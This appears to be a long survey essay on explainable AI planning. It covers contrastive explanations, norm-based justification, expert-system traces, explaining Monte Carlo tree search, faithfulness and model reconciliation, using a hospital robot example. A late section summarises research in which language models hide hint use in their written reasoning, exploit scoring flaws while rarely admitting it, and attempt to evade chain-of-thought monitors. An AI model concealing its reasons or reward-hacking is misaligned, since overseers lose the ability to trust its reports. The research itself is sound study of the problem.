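The favourite explanation consisted of beliefs and valuings, and explanations without valuings came last. Some earlier researchers had limited explanations to a single belief or desire, but Winikoff and Sidorenko conclude that such explanations are too short.

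The preference for valuings may partly reflect the scenario. The participants expected to walk or cycle, so the question had two foils. The missing bicycle explains why they aren't cycling, but only the valuing explains why SAM preferred the bus to walking. If the bus had been the only way home, the beliefs might have been enough to explain the choice.

The result for links is weaker than it appears. Only one of the five explanations contained a link, and it was also the longest, so people may have disliked its length. Winikoff and Sidorenko make this point and advise against dropping links before further tests, though they mention an earlier study by Harbers and colleagues in which people also rarely chose links. Besides, most adults already know that taking a bus requires a ticket. When a planner reverses the current through a transformer hours before the evening peak, people may want to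 know what the action is for.

### The 2026 experiment

Winikoff's 2026 paper tested whether contrastive explanations work better than full ones, and whether either is better than none. Of the 161 responses collected through Prolific, 104 remained after excluding 30 people who had failed at least one attention check and another 27 whose answers to two sets of questions about trust were inconsistent.

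Participants were split into three groups of roughly 35 people: one received full explanations, one received contrastive explanations and one received none. They read three scenarios about a pancake-making robot and three about a search-and-rescue drone. The program generated the explanations, but they were put into words by hand. At the end, participants in all three groups saw both kinds of explanation for every scenario and chose the one they preferred.

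| Measure | Contrastive compared with full | Compared with no explanation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trust in the system | Higher for both systems | No significant difference for either kind |
| Belief that the system acted correctly | Higher in 2 of 6 scenarios | Lower with full explanations in 2 of 6 scenarios; no significant difference for contrastive ones |
| Feeling of understanding the system | Higher in 1 of 6 scenarios | Not asked |
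| Quality and level of detail | No significant difference | Not asked |
| Preference when shown both | Contrastive in 2 scenarios, full in 2, neither in 2 | Not applicable |

On a five-point scale, median trust in the pancake robot was 3.5 with contrastive explanations and 3.0 with full ones. For the drone, the medians were 3.67 and 3.17. The difference for the drone is only just significant (p = 0.042), and only the difference for the pancake robot (p = 0.009) would remain significant after a correction for testing two systems.

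Median trust without any explanation was 3.33 for the pancake robot and 3.5 for the drone, slightly but not significantly higher than with full explanations. In two scenarios, however, people who got no explanation were significantly more confident that the system had done the right thing than people who got a full one. Winikoff suspects that long or complicated explanations can reduce confidence. A list of six reasons may also give people more to disagree with.

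The mixed preferences may be due to poorly chosen foils. In one pancake scenario, the contrastive explanation covered why the robot flipped the pancake with a spatula instead of throwing it. The program left out that the pancake was ready to be flipped, since that was true for both methods. Someone who had never thought of throwing the pancake would have found this fact more useful, and people preferred the full explanation in this scenario. Winikoff recommends letting users name the foil themselves.

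The study excluded 27 people because of their answers about trust, though trust was one of the main outcomes. If one kind of explanation made people's answers less consistent, these exclusions could have distorted the comparison. The systems also behaved as they should, so higher trust was appropriate. It would be a serious drawback if contrastive explanations also increased trust in a robot that had made a bad choice, but the study can't show whether they would.

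An earlier study of self-driving cars by Omeiza and colleagues used a more practical measure. Winikoff reports that contrastive explanations did not significantly improve people's understanding in that study, but people who received them were better at assigning responsibility for a collision or near miss.

### Fitting the agent's preferences and being right

All these methods justify a plan by showing that it fits the agent's own goals and preferences. But when we ask a person to justify what they did, we often want to know whether it was right by standards that other people share.

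An account of a plan based on the agent's preferences can be correct without justifying the plan. Suppose a careless designer had given noise no weight. The robot would then take the lift at a cost of 6 and wake the patients. Its preference account would be correct, because 6 is less than 9, but it would have no good answer for a patient who asked what justified waking them.

Kolarova and Schmude (2025), in *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects*, argue that explainable AI usually answers "What does the system do?" and should also answer "Why is the system justified in doing this?" for the people subject to its decisions. In their view, a justification should appeal to norms, take the form of an argument and be open to challenge. They also argue that having to provide one would encourage the people who build and run a system to think about their accountability.

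Langley says that an agent has normative agency if it follows the norms of its society, including laws, customs and moral principles, as far as possible. It has justified agency if it also explains its activities in terms of those norms. His main example is a driver who takes a friend with a ruptured appendix to hospital. The driver speeds, runs red lights and even drives on the pavement, and afterwards justifies breaking these norms by appealing to a more important one, saving a life.

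A designer can give an agent norms either as rules about what it may do or as values attached to outcomes, such as the hospital robot's noise penalty. The hospital could instead ban robots from the lift at night. The route would usually be the same, but the justification would change from "the noise outweighs the saving" to "I'm not allowed to". If something blocks the outer corridor, a robot with the penalty takes the lift at a cost of 11 and delivers the medicine, while a robot under the ban can't reach the ward at all.

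Langley also lists things that agents still need to handle, and the hospital robot fails on at least two of them. First, some norms apply only in certain situations, but the robot's penalty is the same in the afternoon, when the patients are awake. Second, other factors can make it acceptable to break a norm. If the medicine were urgent, most people would accept some noise, but the robot's model doesn't include urgency, so the robot could neither act on it nor mention it.

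### Whether justified agency comes for free

Langley hypothesises that any system with both explainable agency and normative agency will also have justified agency, with no extra machinery. He argues that norms can be treated much like goals. Planners can already handle goals that apply throughout a plan, such as never entering a certain area, and many norms have this form. An agent that can explain its choices by its goals should then be able to explain them by its norms in the same way.

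He stresses that this is an empirical claim and doesn't follow from the definitions. He says it could be false if norms require richer explanations than goals do, if taking norms into account involves kinds of reasoning beyond goals and utilities, or if questions about norms need new kinds of answers.

A simpler problem is that a robot can follow a norm without being able to cite it. Suppose a designer leaves the staff changing room off the robot's map, so it never drives through that room. The robot follows the norm of respecting people's privacy, and it can explain every choice between the routes it knows. But if the nurse asks why it doesn't take the short cut through the changing room, it can't mention privacy, because its model contains neither the room nor the norm. The robot has explainable agency and normative agency, at least in this respect, but not justified agency.

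Langley could reply that he meant agents that represent their norms explicitly and reason about them. He does say that the hypothesis depends largely on the intuition that norms are a kind of goal. This reply would rule out the changing room example, but it would also make the hypothesis less surprising, since an agent that already weighs its norms while planning has most of what it needs to talk about them.

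The hypothesis also depends on how much a justification has to include. By Langley's definition, the robot only has to say that it avoided the lift because people should not disturb sleeping patients. Kolarova and Schmude would also want the nurse to be able to challenge this. If she asked why disturbing the patients should carry a penalty of 5, when a penalty of 2 would have sent the robot by lift, the robot could not answer, because only whoever set the penalty would know the reasons for it, if there were any.

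Langley proposes testing the hypothesis by separately developing two extensions to an existing agent, one that lets it explain its decisions and one that makes it follow norms. Researchers would then combine them and check whether the agent gives acceptable normative explanations. He suggests using a simulator for city driving, where laws, customs and moral principles often conflict. The result would depend on who judges the explanations. Someone who shares the designer's norms might accept "I was avoiding noise" straight away, while a nurse with a patient in pain might not.

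## Describing how a plan was found, and whether the description is true

The robot could also give the nurse a process account, which describes how it found its route. Programs can produce such accounts with little extra work because they can record what they do as they run, and many of the earliest programs that explained themselves did this.

### Traces and justifications in expert systems

In the 1970s, researchers at MIT built the Digitalis Therapy Advisor, an expert system that helped doctors prescribe the heart drug digitalis. Too much digitalis is poisonous, so the program lowered the dose for patients with conditions that made them more sensitive to it. It explained its advice by translating its code, or a record of the code running (a trace), into English.

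*Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs* (Swartout, 1981) reproduces the trace for a patient with myxedema, a thyroid condition. The trace shows that the program asked about myxedema, moved the condition from one internal list to another, set a "factor of reduction" to 0.67 and added myxedema to its reasons for reduction. The trace is accurate, but several of the steps are bookkeeping that would only puzzle a doctor, and it doesn't explain why a patient with myxedema should get less of the drug.

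In 1979, Swartout had medical students and fellows run the program and ask questions aloud. One asked how it had calculated a target that seemed rather low, and the program could explain this. Another asked, "Why do we want to make a temporary reduction?" The program could not explain this, so Swartout told them that the patient was about to have surgery, which can increase sensitivity to digitalis. The programmers had used medical knowledge like this to write the program, but the program didn't need it to run. Swartout compares this to baking a cake without knowing why the recipe includes baking powder.

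Swartout's solution was XPLAIN, a program that wrote the adviser and recorded why it wrote each part. XPLAIN started with medical facts, such as that high calcium can cause the same dangerous heart rhythms as too much digitalis. It also had general principles, such as giving less of a drug to a patient who has something that worsens its harmful effects. It split the goal "administer digitalis" into smaller and smaller goals until it reached basic operations, and stored the whole tree. If a doctor asked why the adviser was lowering a dose, the system looked up that step in the tree and reported the fact and the principle behind it. Like a trace, this justification is a history, but it records how the adviser was written rather than how it ran.

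Clancey (1982), in *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System*, found the same gap in MYCIN, which diagnosed infections. MYCIN had a rule against prescribing the antibiotic tetracycline to children under eight, but it did not contain the reason for the rule, which is that the drug settles in growing bones and permanently discolours the teeth.

MYCIN also tried the rules for each question in numerical order, and the numbers were arbitrary. If a student asked why it had considered one kind of meningitis before another, the true and complete answer was often that the rule had a lower number. This mattered to Clancey because he wanted to use MYCIN to teach medical students how to reason, and a student who copied the order would have learned something with no medical basis.

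### The order of the hospital robot's search

Suppose the hospital robot's planner always extends the lowest-cost partial route it has found so far, and stops when the lowest-cost route on its list reaches the ward. This standard method is guaranteed to find the lowest-cost route. The planner ignores the main corridor and the service door because the robot can't use them.

| Step | Route the planner extends | What it finds |
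| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | None yet, at the pharmacy (0) | To the lift for 3, or to the far corner for 4 |
| 2 | To the lift (3) | On to the ward for 3 + 8 = 11 |
| 3 | To the far corner (4) | On to the ward for 4 + 5 = 9 |
| 4 | To the ward by the outer corridor (9) | This is now the cheapest route on the list and it is complete, so the planner stops |

The planner looks at the lift first because 3 is less than 4, but it chooses the outer corridor because 9 is less than 11. "I looked at the lift first" is true, but it is not a reason for taking the outer corridor and, if anything, makes that choice sound odd.

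We can check this by changing the costs. If the first leg of the lift route cost 5 and the second cost 6, the total would still be 11. The planner would then look at the outer corridor first, and the robot would take the same route as before. If the noise penalty were 2 instead of 5, the planner would still look at the lift first, but the robot would take it. So the order in which the planner looks at the routes and the route it chooses can change independently.

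### Stored decisions and pictures of search

To give a process account after a trip, the robot needs a record of its decisions. Langley divides the task into four jobs: producing the relevant information while planning, storing it, finding the right part when someone asks a question, and communicating it. The last two may be hard, because the search above takes four steps but a planner for a whole hospital might take millions, and Langley wants the answer to contain no more detail than the question requires.

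Programmers often look at the search directly. *Posthoc* (Zheng, Harabor and Wybrow, 2025) presents a tool that reads a text record of a search, including each time the program extends a partial solution, and draws what happened. *WEB PLANNER* (Magnaguagno, Pereira and colleagues) draws a planner's search for beginners who find plan generation hard to follow and for experienced users looking for mistakes.

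These pictures quickly become unmanageable. Baier and Kaisers point out in *Explainable Search* that a search tree can have thousands of nodes, each with its own statistics, and that even the algorithm's designer finds such a tree hard to debug. They consider it impossible for an end user to understand one in real time.

### Explaining Monte Carlo tree search

Much of the work on explaining search concerns Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which planners use when there are too many possible futures to examine. The program simulates some of these futures and records how often it has tried each option and how well its simulations turned out on average. It mostly tries options that look promising, but occasionally tries others. When time runs out, it typically picks the option it has tried most often.

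An, Baier and colleagues (2024), in *Enabling MCTS Explainability for Sequential Planning Through Computation Tree Logic*, developed an explanation method for a transport service whose planner assigns each new passenger to a vehicle. The dispatcher who receives the recommendation may know nothing about search algorithms. The method works as follows:

1. The dispatcher fills in a template, such as "Is it expected that [passenger 1] will be [dropped off] [late]?"
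2. The program turns the question into the formula AG(t_est ≤ t_d + t_a). Here t_est is the estimated drop-off time, t_d is the time the passenger asked for, and t_a is the delay the service allows. AG means "in every state on every branch".
3. The program checks each node of the search tree against the formula, flags the nodes where it is false, and records how late the passenger would be.
4. It calculates how often the passenger would be late, along with the average delay and its range, and puts these numbers into a second template.

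In the paper's example, the planner simulates about 150 futures. The explanation is that the passenger would be late in about 10% of them, by 19 to 27 minutes (23 on average), mainly because the vehicle makes about four other stops first. Reporting only whether the formula is true would be much less useful, since a single late arrival in 150 futures makes it false.

If the dispatcher asks why the planner didn't choose another vehicle, the program first checks the firm rules, such as the number of seats, and then checks for delays. But MCTS explores unpromising options less, so the tree may contain very little about that vehicle. The dispatcher can then ask for more detail, and the program continues the search from that branch.

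The extra search gives the dispatcher useful information, but that information can't be part of the reason for the original decision, because the planner didn't have it at the time. A delay found in the original tree may not be the reason either. The planner chooses by a weighted total that covers completed trips, pick-up times and drop-off times, so a vehicle could be rejected because of one of these while the explanation mentions another. The 10% is the share of nodes with a delay, which may differ from the probability of a delay because MCTS explores good options more thoroughly than bad ones.

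An and colleagues showed 82 people five routing situations and asked them to rate three kinds of explanation: the text, a map of the vehicles and passengers, and a picture of the search tree. The text got the highest ratings for understandability, satisfaction, completeness and help in judging the planner's reliability. The search tree was rated below the map for understandability and satisfaction, and people's understanding of it did not noticeably improve over the five situations. About 60% of the participants knew at least the basics of MCTS, so unfamiliarity can't fully explain the search tree's lower ratings. The study relied on ratings and did not test whether anyone could spot a bad recommendation. The text also contained details that the map lacked, so we can't tell how much of its advantage came from being text.

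Later systems let people ask questions in their own words. *Combining LLMs with Logic-Based Framework to Explain MCTS* (An, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to translate questions into logic, and a program then checks the tree as before. *Toward Template-Free Explainability for Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Lu, Bahavarnia and colleagues, 2026) drops the logic because experts have to revise it whenever the task changes. Its language model finds the part of the recorded tree relevant to the question and writes the answer from that part's statistics.

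Lu and colleagues tested this system on 21 questions about an agent that has to cross a slippery frozen lake without falling into a hole. Fifteen of the 21 explanations mentioned everything they should have, such as the chosen action and the risks, but what they mentioned was not necessarily correct. In the example printed in the paper, the risk of moving down is 34.1% in one paragraph and 78.4% in the next. The language model was Llama 3.3, which is now old, and a current one would probably make fewer such errors. But an accurate record doesn't guarantee an accurate explanation, so a program should still check the numbers.

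### When the history of the search is the reason

With MCTS, the move an agent chooses can depend on the history of the search. *Towards Explaining Monte-Carlo Tree Search by Using Its Enhancements* (Kowalski, Winands and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that explains its moves in Ludii, a system with more than 1,400 games. In a game of Gomoku, where players try to get five stones in a row, the agent chose a move with an estimated 54.91% chance of winning, even though 95 other moves had higher estimates, the highest being 100%.

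The agent did not pick the move most likely to win, as most people would assume. It chose the move partly because of another statistic, which averages the results of simulated games in which a player made that move at any later point. The 100% estimate probably came from very few simulations, so it was sensible not to rely on it. In a game of Ultimate Tic-Tac-Toe, the agent rejected a move whose estimate was 0.02 percentage points higher because it had tried that move less often. The explanations included both facts. Explanations that gave only the estimated chances of winning would have left out the reason for the choice.

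The same could happen to the hospital robot if its planner had to stop after step 2. The planner would have found only one complete route, by the lift at 11, and the robot would take it. If the nurse asked why it hadn't taken the outer corridor, comparing the two routes would only show that it should have. The correct answer would be that the planner ran out of time before working out the second route.

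### Whether users need to know about the search

Fox and colleagues doubt that most people want a process account. They don't present this as a formal argument, but we can put it together from their paper:

1. Someone who asks for an explanation wants a piece of knowledge that they lack and think the system has.
2. The steps of the algorithm are generally not that piece of knowledge, and they involve terms that lay people don't use.
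3. A program that has the planner's model can check a plan and compare it with alternatives without referring to the search.
4. So an explanation for a lay user can come from the model, the plan and the alternatives.

This argument works well for the nurse. She doesn't know that the main corridor is closed or that the robot counts noise, and both facts are in the model. Telling her about the four steps of the search would add nothing.

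The second premise has exceptions. The medical student who asked how the Digitalis Advisor had calculated its target was not a programmer but wanted to know about the method. Swartout argues that users should be able to ask about methods whenever they are suspicious of a program's advice, because expert systems rely on rules of thumb that can fail in unusual cases. A process account can also be easy to understand and free of technical terms, as in "I ran out of time before checking the outer corridor."

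The third premise is true, but the conclusion follows only if the planner has found a plan that stands up to the comparison. Baier and Kaisers object that explanation research often assumes the agent's plan is optimal, whereas an agent that searches while it acts is always working on its plans and rarely has time to finish them. The person it is talking to may also know something it has missed. When the search is unfinished, people need to know what it covered to decide how far to rely on the result.

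Process accounts are also useful for debugging. If the robot took the lift at 11 even though its planner had time to find the route at 9, the model would show that something had gone wrong but not what. A record of the search could show whether the planner had miscalculated a cost, dropped the outer corridor from its list or stopped too early. But programmers do most debugging, so this use doesn't count against what Fox and colleagues say about lay users.

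Accountability is a stronger objection, because it can matter to people who never look at code. Suppose a patient is harmed because medicine arrived late. The hospital investigating may want to know whether the robot had been told the order was urgent, and whether it considered a faster route. The model and the plan can show that a faster route existed, but not whether the robot considered it. Langley and colleagues give a similar example, in which a military robot abandons an important goal for another and then has to justify this to its commander.

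### A robot that acts from habit

A process account is supposed to be faithful, meaning it correctly reports what produced the decision. It is less obvious whether a justification must be faithful too. Suppose somebody programmed the hospital robot to always take the outer corridor when the main one is closed, without comparing any costs. When the nurse asks why it went that way, a separate program works out the costs, and the robot replies, "I took it because it costs 9 and the lift costs 11."

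Both numbers are correct, and the route is the best one, but the robot did not choose it for the stated reason. This matters when conditions change. If the noise penalty falls to 2, the nurse will expect the robot to switch to the lift, but it will keep taking the outer corridor.

The reply would be fine if she only wanted to know whether this was a good route. The robot could also reword it to be true: "I always go this way when the main corridor is closed. Today it's also the best route, since it costs 9 and the lift costs 11." This justifies the route without misdescribing how the robot chose it.

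The case is less clear if the programmer chose the habit by making the same comparison last month. The costs then help explain why the robot took this route, but the programmer weighed them, not the robot. XPLAIN gives this kind of reason when it reports the medical facts behind a step. The answer is faithful if it makes clear who made the comparison and when. The nurse then knows to ask whether the habit is out of date.

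### The demand for genuine reasons

Langley argues that when nobody can interpret how an agent makes its decisions, a plausible rationalisation after the fact is not acceptable. He counts only genuine insight into why the agent acted as a reasonable account. He concludes that agents should make decisions in ways that are transparent and easy to communicate, so an opaque policy learned from many examples would not be good enough.

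Moore and Paris (1991), in *Requirements for an expert system explanation facility*, similarly wanted an expert system's explanations to reflect its actual knowledge and reasoning. They concluded that the system should generate explanations from the same knowledge it uses to solve problems. If programmers write the explanations in advance, the system may later change while the text stays the same.

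Other researchers have departed from the trace. Wick and Thompson (1992), in *Reconstructive expert system explanation*, argue that traces suit the engineers who maintain a system better than its users, and that a good explanation for users often has to reorganise the actual line of reasoning substantially and add information to support the result. Kühn and Birk, in *Reconstructive Integrated Explanation of Lathe Production Plans*, go further. Their tool explains plans for making parts on a lathe without using any record of how the system arrived at them, by reconstructing lines of reasoning that could justify whatever the user is questioning.

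This approach works with any planner, even one that keeps no records, and anyone with the model can check the result. It also spares the user the planner's false starts and bookkeeping. The contrastive explanations of Krarup and colleagues work in much the same way, since they compare the plan with an alternative that the planner may never have considered.

I don't think these explanations conflict with Langley's demand if they are presented as arguments for the plan. "This route costs 9 and the lift would cost 11" is true regardless of how the planner found the route. Langley's objection applies when the robot claims that this comparison led to its decision.

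An explanation can be useful without being true. Bacterial meningitis lowers the level of glucose in the fluid around the brain, and Clancey reports that medical students have long remembered this by thinking of bacteria eating the glucose. Research has discredited that explanation, but it still helps students remember that the level falls. An untrue explanation from a robot would be risky, because people also use a robot's explanations to predict what it will do.

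### How well people report their own reasons

People may often fail to meet Langley's standard. He concedes that people's reports about their past decisions are seldom perfect, though he thinks they often reveal something important about the decision. When Clancey asked physicians to justify rules they believed and followed, they very often couldn't explain why the rules were correct. Others produced a rationale so slowly and tentatively that they clearly hadn't consciously gone through it before.

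*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes a study that asked shoppers to choose the best of four pairs of stockings, which were identical. The shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. None of them mentioned position as a reason, and when asked, almost all denied that it could have mattered. Nisbett and Wilson suspect that people looked from left to right and held off choosing until they had seen the last pair. If so, the order of the search affected their choice, but they explained the choice by the qualities of the stockings.

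Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) asked people to choose the more attractive of two photographed faces, then sometimes secretly handed them the other photograph before asking them to explain their choice. Participants noticed at most about a quarter of the swaps. The rest of the time, they gave reasons for a choice they hadn't made, and some mentioned features that only the face they had rejected had.

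These experiments show that a sincere and sensible explanation can be false. They don't show that people are usually wrong about their reasons, because the participants had little at stake and the options were identical or similar. This doesn't excuse false explanations from robots, because a robot with a conventional planner can keep a record of what influenced its choices, which the shoppers didn't have.

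### The written reasoning of language models

Some newer agents choose their actions with a language model, which often writes out its reasoning before giving an answer. If such a model controlled the hospital robot, it might write that the main corridor is closed, that the outer corridor costs 9 and the lift 11, and that it will therefore take the outer corridor. This may not be a true process account, even though it was written during the process, because the model might have chosen the outer corridor regardless of what it wrote, like the robot that acts from habit.

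Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is A. When a model changed its answer to match the hint, the hint had probably caused the change, so the researchers checked whether the written reasoning mentioned it. Averaged across six kinds of hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged using the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%.

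Researchers trained a model on tasks where it could earn a reward by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of solving the problem. The model learned to exploit the flaw more than 99% of the time, but in five of the six tasks, it mentioned this in its reasoning less than 2% of the time.

Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) looked for unfaithful reasoning without planting hints. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, they asked models pairs of questions, such as whether X is larger than Y and whether Y is larger than X. If a model consistently answers yes to both and gives a plausible argument each time, the arguments can't be determining its answers. This happened in 13% of pairs for GPT-4o-mini, 0.37% for DeepSeek R1, and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it wrote out its reasoning at length.

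DeepSeek R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet look very unfaithful in one study and almost perfectly faithful in the other. The first test uses hints so easy that a model can follow them without writing about them. The second detects unfaithfulness only when a model contradicts itself, so it misses a bias that leaves the answers consistent. All these models are now well out of date, and the percentages may be quite different for current models.

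In *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors*, Emmons, Jenner and colleagues (2025) argue that the difficulty of the task is crucial. They made the hints harder to use, so that a model had to work something out before it could benefit from them. The models' written reasoning then generally showed that they had used the hints. A model can leave out an influence that takes no work to act on, but it is much harder to leave out a calculation that it can only do by writing it down. If they are right, we should trust written reasoning less for the hospital robot's choice between 9 and 11, which a model could make without writing anything, than for a schedule of fifty deliveries.

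### Whether to read the text as thought at all

In *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025), Subbarao Kambhampati, who also co-wrote the 2020 survey of explainable planning, joins Stechly and other colleagues in rejecting the usual view that the text a model writes before its answer is a record of its thinking. If training rewards a model only for a correct final answer, nothing requires the earlier text to be true or even meaningful. It might help the model reach the answer in some other way. People who read it as thought may trust the answer more than they should.

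The best evidence for this comes from planning. In *Beyond Semantics*, Stechly, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025) trained small models from scratch to find paths through mazes. Each training example included the steps of A*, a standard search algorithm related to the one in the hospital example, followed by the path it found. Because A* has exact rules, a program could check every step the models wrote. Models trained on correct steps often found a correct path after writing invalid steps. The researchers also trained models on examples that paired each maze with the steps for a different one. These models performed about as well as those trained on correct steps, and in some tests better.

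The maze results show that writing out steps can improve a model's answers even when the steps are not a correct derivation of them, but they don't establish this for large models that write in ordinary language. Those models learned from huge amounts of human text, in which the steps of an argument usually support the conclusion, whereas the maze models were trained only on mazes. The results of Emmons and colleagues also suggest that large models use what they write when a task is hard enough.

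Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) offer a more practical reply in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*. They accept that written reasoning is an incomplete record, but think it is worth monitoring because it can still reveal when a model intends to misbehave. This is compatible with much of what Kambhampati and colleagues say. If a model writes that it is going to cheat, that is a good reason to look closely at what it does next, but we can't conclude that a model is behaving well just because it writes nothing suspicious.

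In the hospital robot example, the nurse wouldn't have to settle this debate. Anyone with the map and the costs can check that the outer corridor is the better route without relying on the language model's explanation. To test whether the costs determined the choice, the hospital could lower the noise penalty from 5 to 2 in a simulation, keep everything else the same, and see whether the robot switches to the lift. If it still takes the outer corridor, its explanation was wrong.

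## Correcting what the human believes about the task

The nurse questions the robot's route because, by her figures, it is the worst of the three she knows. Her arithmetic is correct, but she has one fact wrong and lacks several others. The robot can help by telling her some of these facts, but it has to decide which ones.

### Knowledge, inference and vocabulary

A knowledge asymmetry is a difference between the agent's model and the human's mental model. *Expectation-Aware Planning* (Sreedharan, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2019) uses the term for cases where people are mistaken about what an agent can do or prefers, so even its best plan may look poor to them. The paper distinguishes this from people's limited ability to work things out, which can also make them ask for an explanation.

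An inferential asymmetry is a difference in how well the human and the agent can work out what follows from the same model. Suppose the nurse had complete and correct data on a fleet of robots with fifty deliveries to make. She would have no false beliefs, but she still couldn't tell whether the schedule was good.

A vocabulary mismatch occurs when the agent makes decisions using concepts the human lacks, or the reverse. For example, a robot might learn from camera images to avoid certain pixel patterns but have no way to tell the nurse what it is avoiding.

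We can tell the three apart by imagining that we give the person every fact in the agent's model. If the plan then makes sense to them, they only lacked knowledge. If they understand the facts but still can't see why the plan is best, the difference is inferential. If they can't understand the facts, the difference is one of vocabulary. The nurse only lacks knowledge, since anyone who knows that the main corridor is closed and the lift costs 11 can see that a cost of 9 is the best available. The service door is a borderline case, because her model contains no such route and she has no name for it, but she knows what a door is and would understand immediately if someone told her about this one.

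The other two differences need different remedies. In *Explain It as Simple as Possible, but No Simpler*, Sreedharan, Srivastava and Kambhampati simplify the model for people who can't reason through all of it. In *Bridging the Gap*, Sreedharan, Soni and colleagues (2020) build explanations from concepts that the user supplies.

### Why an explanation cannot be a soliloquy

Causal traces and cost comparisons use only the agent's own model. Sreedharan, Chakraborti and Kambhampati (2021), in *Foundations of Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, call such an explanation a soliloquy, repeating an argument that they first made with Yu Zhang in 2017. It goes roughly as follows:

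1. In much of the earlier research, planners explained their decisions by their own models, and researchers assumed that this would also help the listener.
2. The assumption may hold for a developer who is debugging the system and knows its model well.
3. End users often have a very different model of the task, especially if they are not experts.
4. A plan that is optimal in the agent's model may therefore look poor or even impossible in theirs.
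5. So the agent should explain a plan by changing the user's model until the plan makes sense in it.

The argument slightly understates how useful soliloquies can be. If the robot breaks down the cost of the lift, the nurse learns about the noise penalty, even though the robot knows nothing about her beliefs. But the robot can't rely on correcting her beliefs by chance. It has no reason to mention the main corridor, which she thinks is the best route, because the corridor was never an option in its own model.

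### Model reconciliation

Model reconciliation means explaining a plan by changing the human's mental model until the plan makes sense in it. To define this precisely, Sreedharan and colleagues break each model into single statements, such as "the main corridor is open at the start" or "the service door route requires a badge". Two models differ in the statements that appear in only one of them.

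Let M_R be the robot's model, M_H the nurse's mental model and π the robot's plan. C(π, M) is the cost of π in model M, which counts as infinite if π doesn't work there, and C*(M) is the lowest cost of any plan in M. An explanation is a set of corrections E that meets three conditions:

- C(π, M_R) = C*(M_R), meaning that the plan is optimal in the robot's model.
- M̂_H = M_H + E, meaning that the corrections turn the nurse's model into an updated one, M̂_H.
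- C(π, M̂_H) = C*(M̂_H), meaning that the plan is also optimal in her updated model.

Each correction has to bring the human's model closer to the robot's, so the robot can't say anything it believes to be false. The definition treats the robot's model as the standard, although a nurse, for example, may well know something the robot doesn't. *Bi-Directional Mental Model Reconciliation for Human-Robot Interaction with Large Language Models* (2025) describes a system in which the human and the robot can correct each other.

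If the nurse names a foil π̂, the third condition can be weaker. The plan only has to work in her updated model and cost less there than π̂, so it is enough to tell her about the noise penalty if she asks about the lift, or about the closure if she asks about the main corridor. If she names no foil, every plan in her model counts as one, so she needs both facts. *Counterfactual Explanations as Plans*, published in 2025, looks for a general logical relationship between contrastive explanations and model updates of this kind.

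### How much to tell the nurse

Suppose the nurse's model differs from the robot's in five ways:

1. The main corridor is closed.
2. The lift route has a noise penalty of 5.
3. There is a route through a service door, with a cost of 7.
4. The service door route requires a badge.
5. The robot's battery is at 60%. She assumes that it is full, but 60% is plenty for any of the routes.

Her opinion of the robot's plan depends on which of these she knows:

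| Corrections she has heard | Main corridor | Service door | Outer corridor | Lift | Best route in her model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 4 | Unknown | 9 | 6 | Main corridor |
| 1 | Closed | Unknown | 9 | 6 | Lift |
| 2 | 4 | Unknown | 9 | 11 | Main corridor |
| 1 and 2 | Closed | Unknown | 9 | 11 | Outer corridor |
| 1, 2 and 3 | Closed | 7 | 9 | 11 | Service door |
| 1, 2, 3 and 4 | Closed | Needs a badge | 9 | 11 | Outer corridor |

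Corrections 1 and 2 are enough to make the outer corridor the best route. But if she later hears about the service door but not the badge, the robot's choice looks wrong again, because 7 is less than 9.

Sreedharan and colleagues judge explanations by several properties. An explanation is complete if no better plan remains in the human's updated model. It is more concise the fewer corrections it contains. It is monotonic, or stable, if it stays complete whichever of the remaining differences the person learns about later. They also consider how easily a planner can compute it. They then define four kinds of explanation:

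| Kind | Definition | For the nurse | Complete? | Concise? | Stable? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plan patch | All differences about the actions in the plan | Nothing | No | Yes | No |
| Minimally complete | The smallest complete explanation | 1 and 2 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Minimally monotonic | The smallest complete explanation that is also stable | 1, 2 and 4 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Model patch | All differences | 1 to 5 | Yes | No | Yes |

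The plan patch is empty because the nurse already has correct beliefs about the outer corridor. Her mistakes are all about routes the robot didn't take, so explaining only what is in the plan would correct none of them.

The stable explanation includes the badge but not the service door, which looks odd but works because the formal definition represents a missing action as a dummy that can never run. The nurse's model therefore already contains a service door route that can't be used. Correction 3 would make it usable. Correction 4 adds the need for a badge, which she will assume the robot lacks because anything not listed in a state is false. In a real conversation, the robot could hardly tell her that the service door needs a badge without revealing that there is a service door, so she would end up knowing four of the five differences.

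Whether the extra correction is worthwhile depends on how long she will deal with the robot. If she works on the ward for years, she will probably find the service door eventually and may wonder why the robot never uses it. A visitor who asks once doesn't need to hear about a route they had never thought of.

The shortest explanation isn't always part of the stable one. Sreedharan and colleagues give the example of a robot called Fetch, which has to tuck in its arm and lower its torso before driving, or it may topple over. Tucking in the arm also lowers the torso. The user knows none of this and can't see why Fetch tucks in its arm before carrying a block. The shortest explanation is that driving requires a tucked arm. But if the user later learns that driving also requires a lowered torso, they will think Fetch has left out a step. The stable explanation is that driving requires a lowered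 torso and that tucking in the arm lowers it, with no mention that driving requires a tucked arm.

Several explanations can also have the same minimal size. They are equally good by the definition, but people may prefer some to others. Sreedharan and colleagues report that people in an earlier study of theirs preferred explanations about the effects of actions.

### Searching through possible models

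To find a minimally complete explanation, the program searches through versions of the human's model, starting with the original and applying one correction at a time. For each version, it runs a planner to check whether the robot's plan is optimal in that version. It checks all versions with one correction before any with two, so the first explanation it finds is also the smallest.

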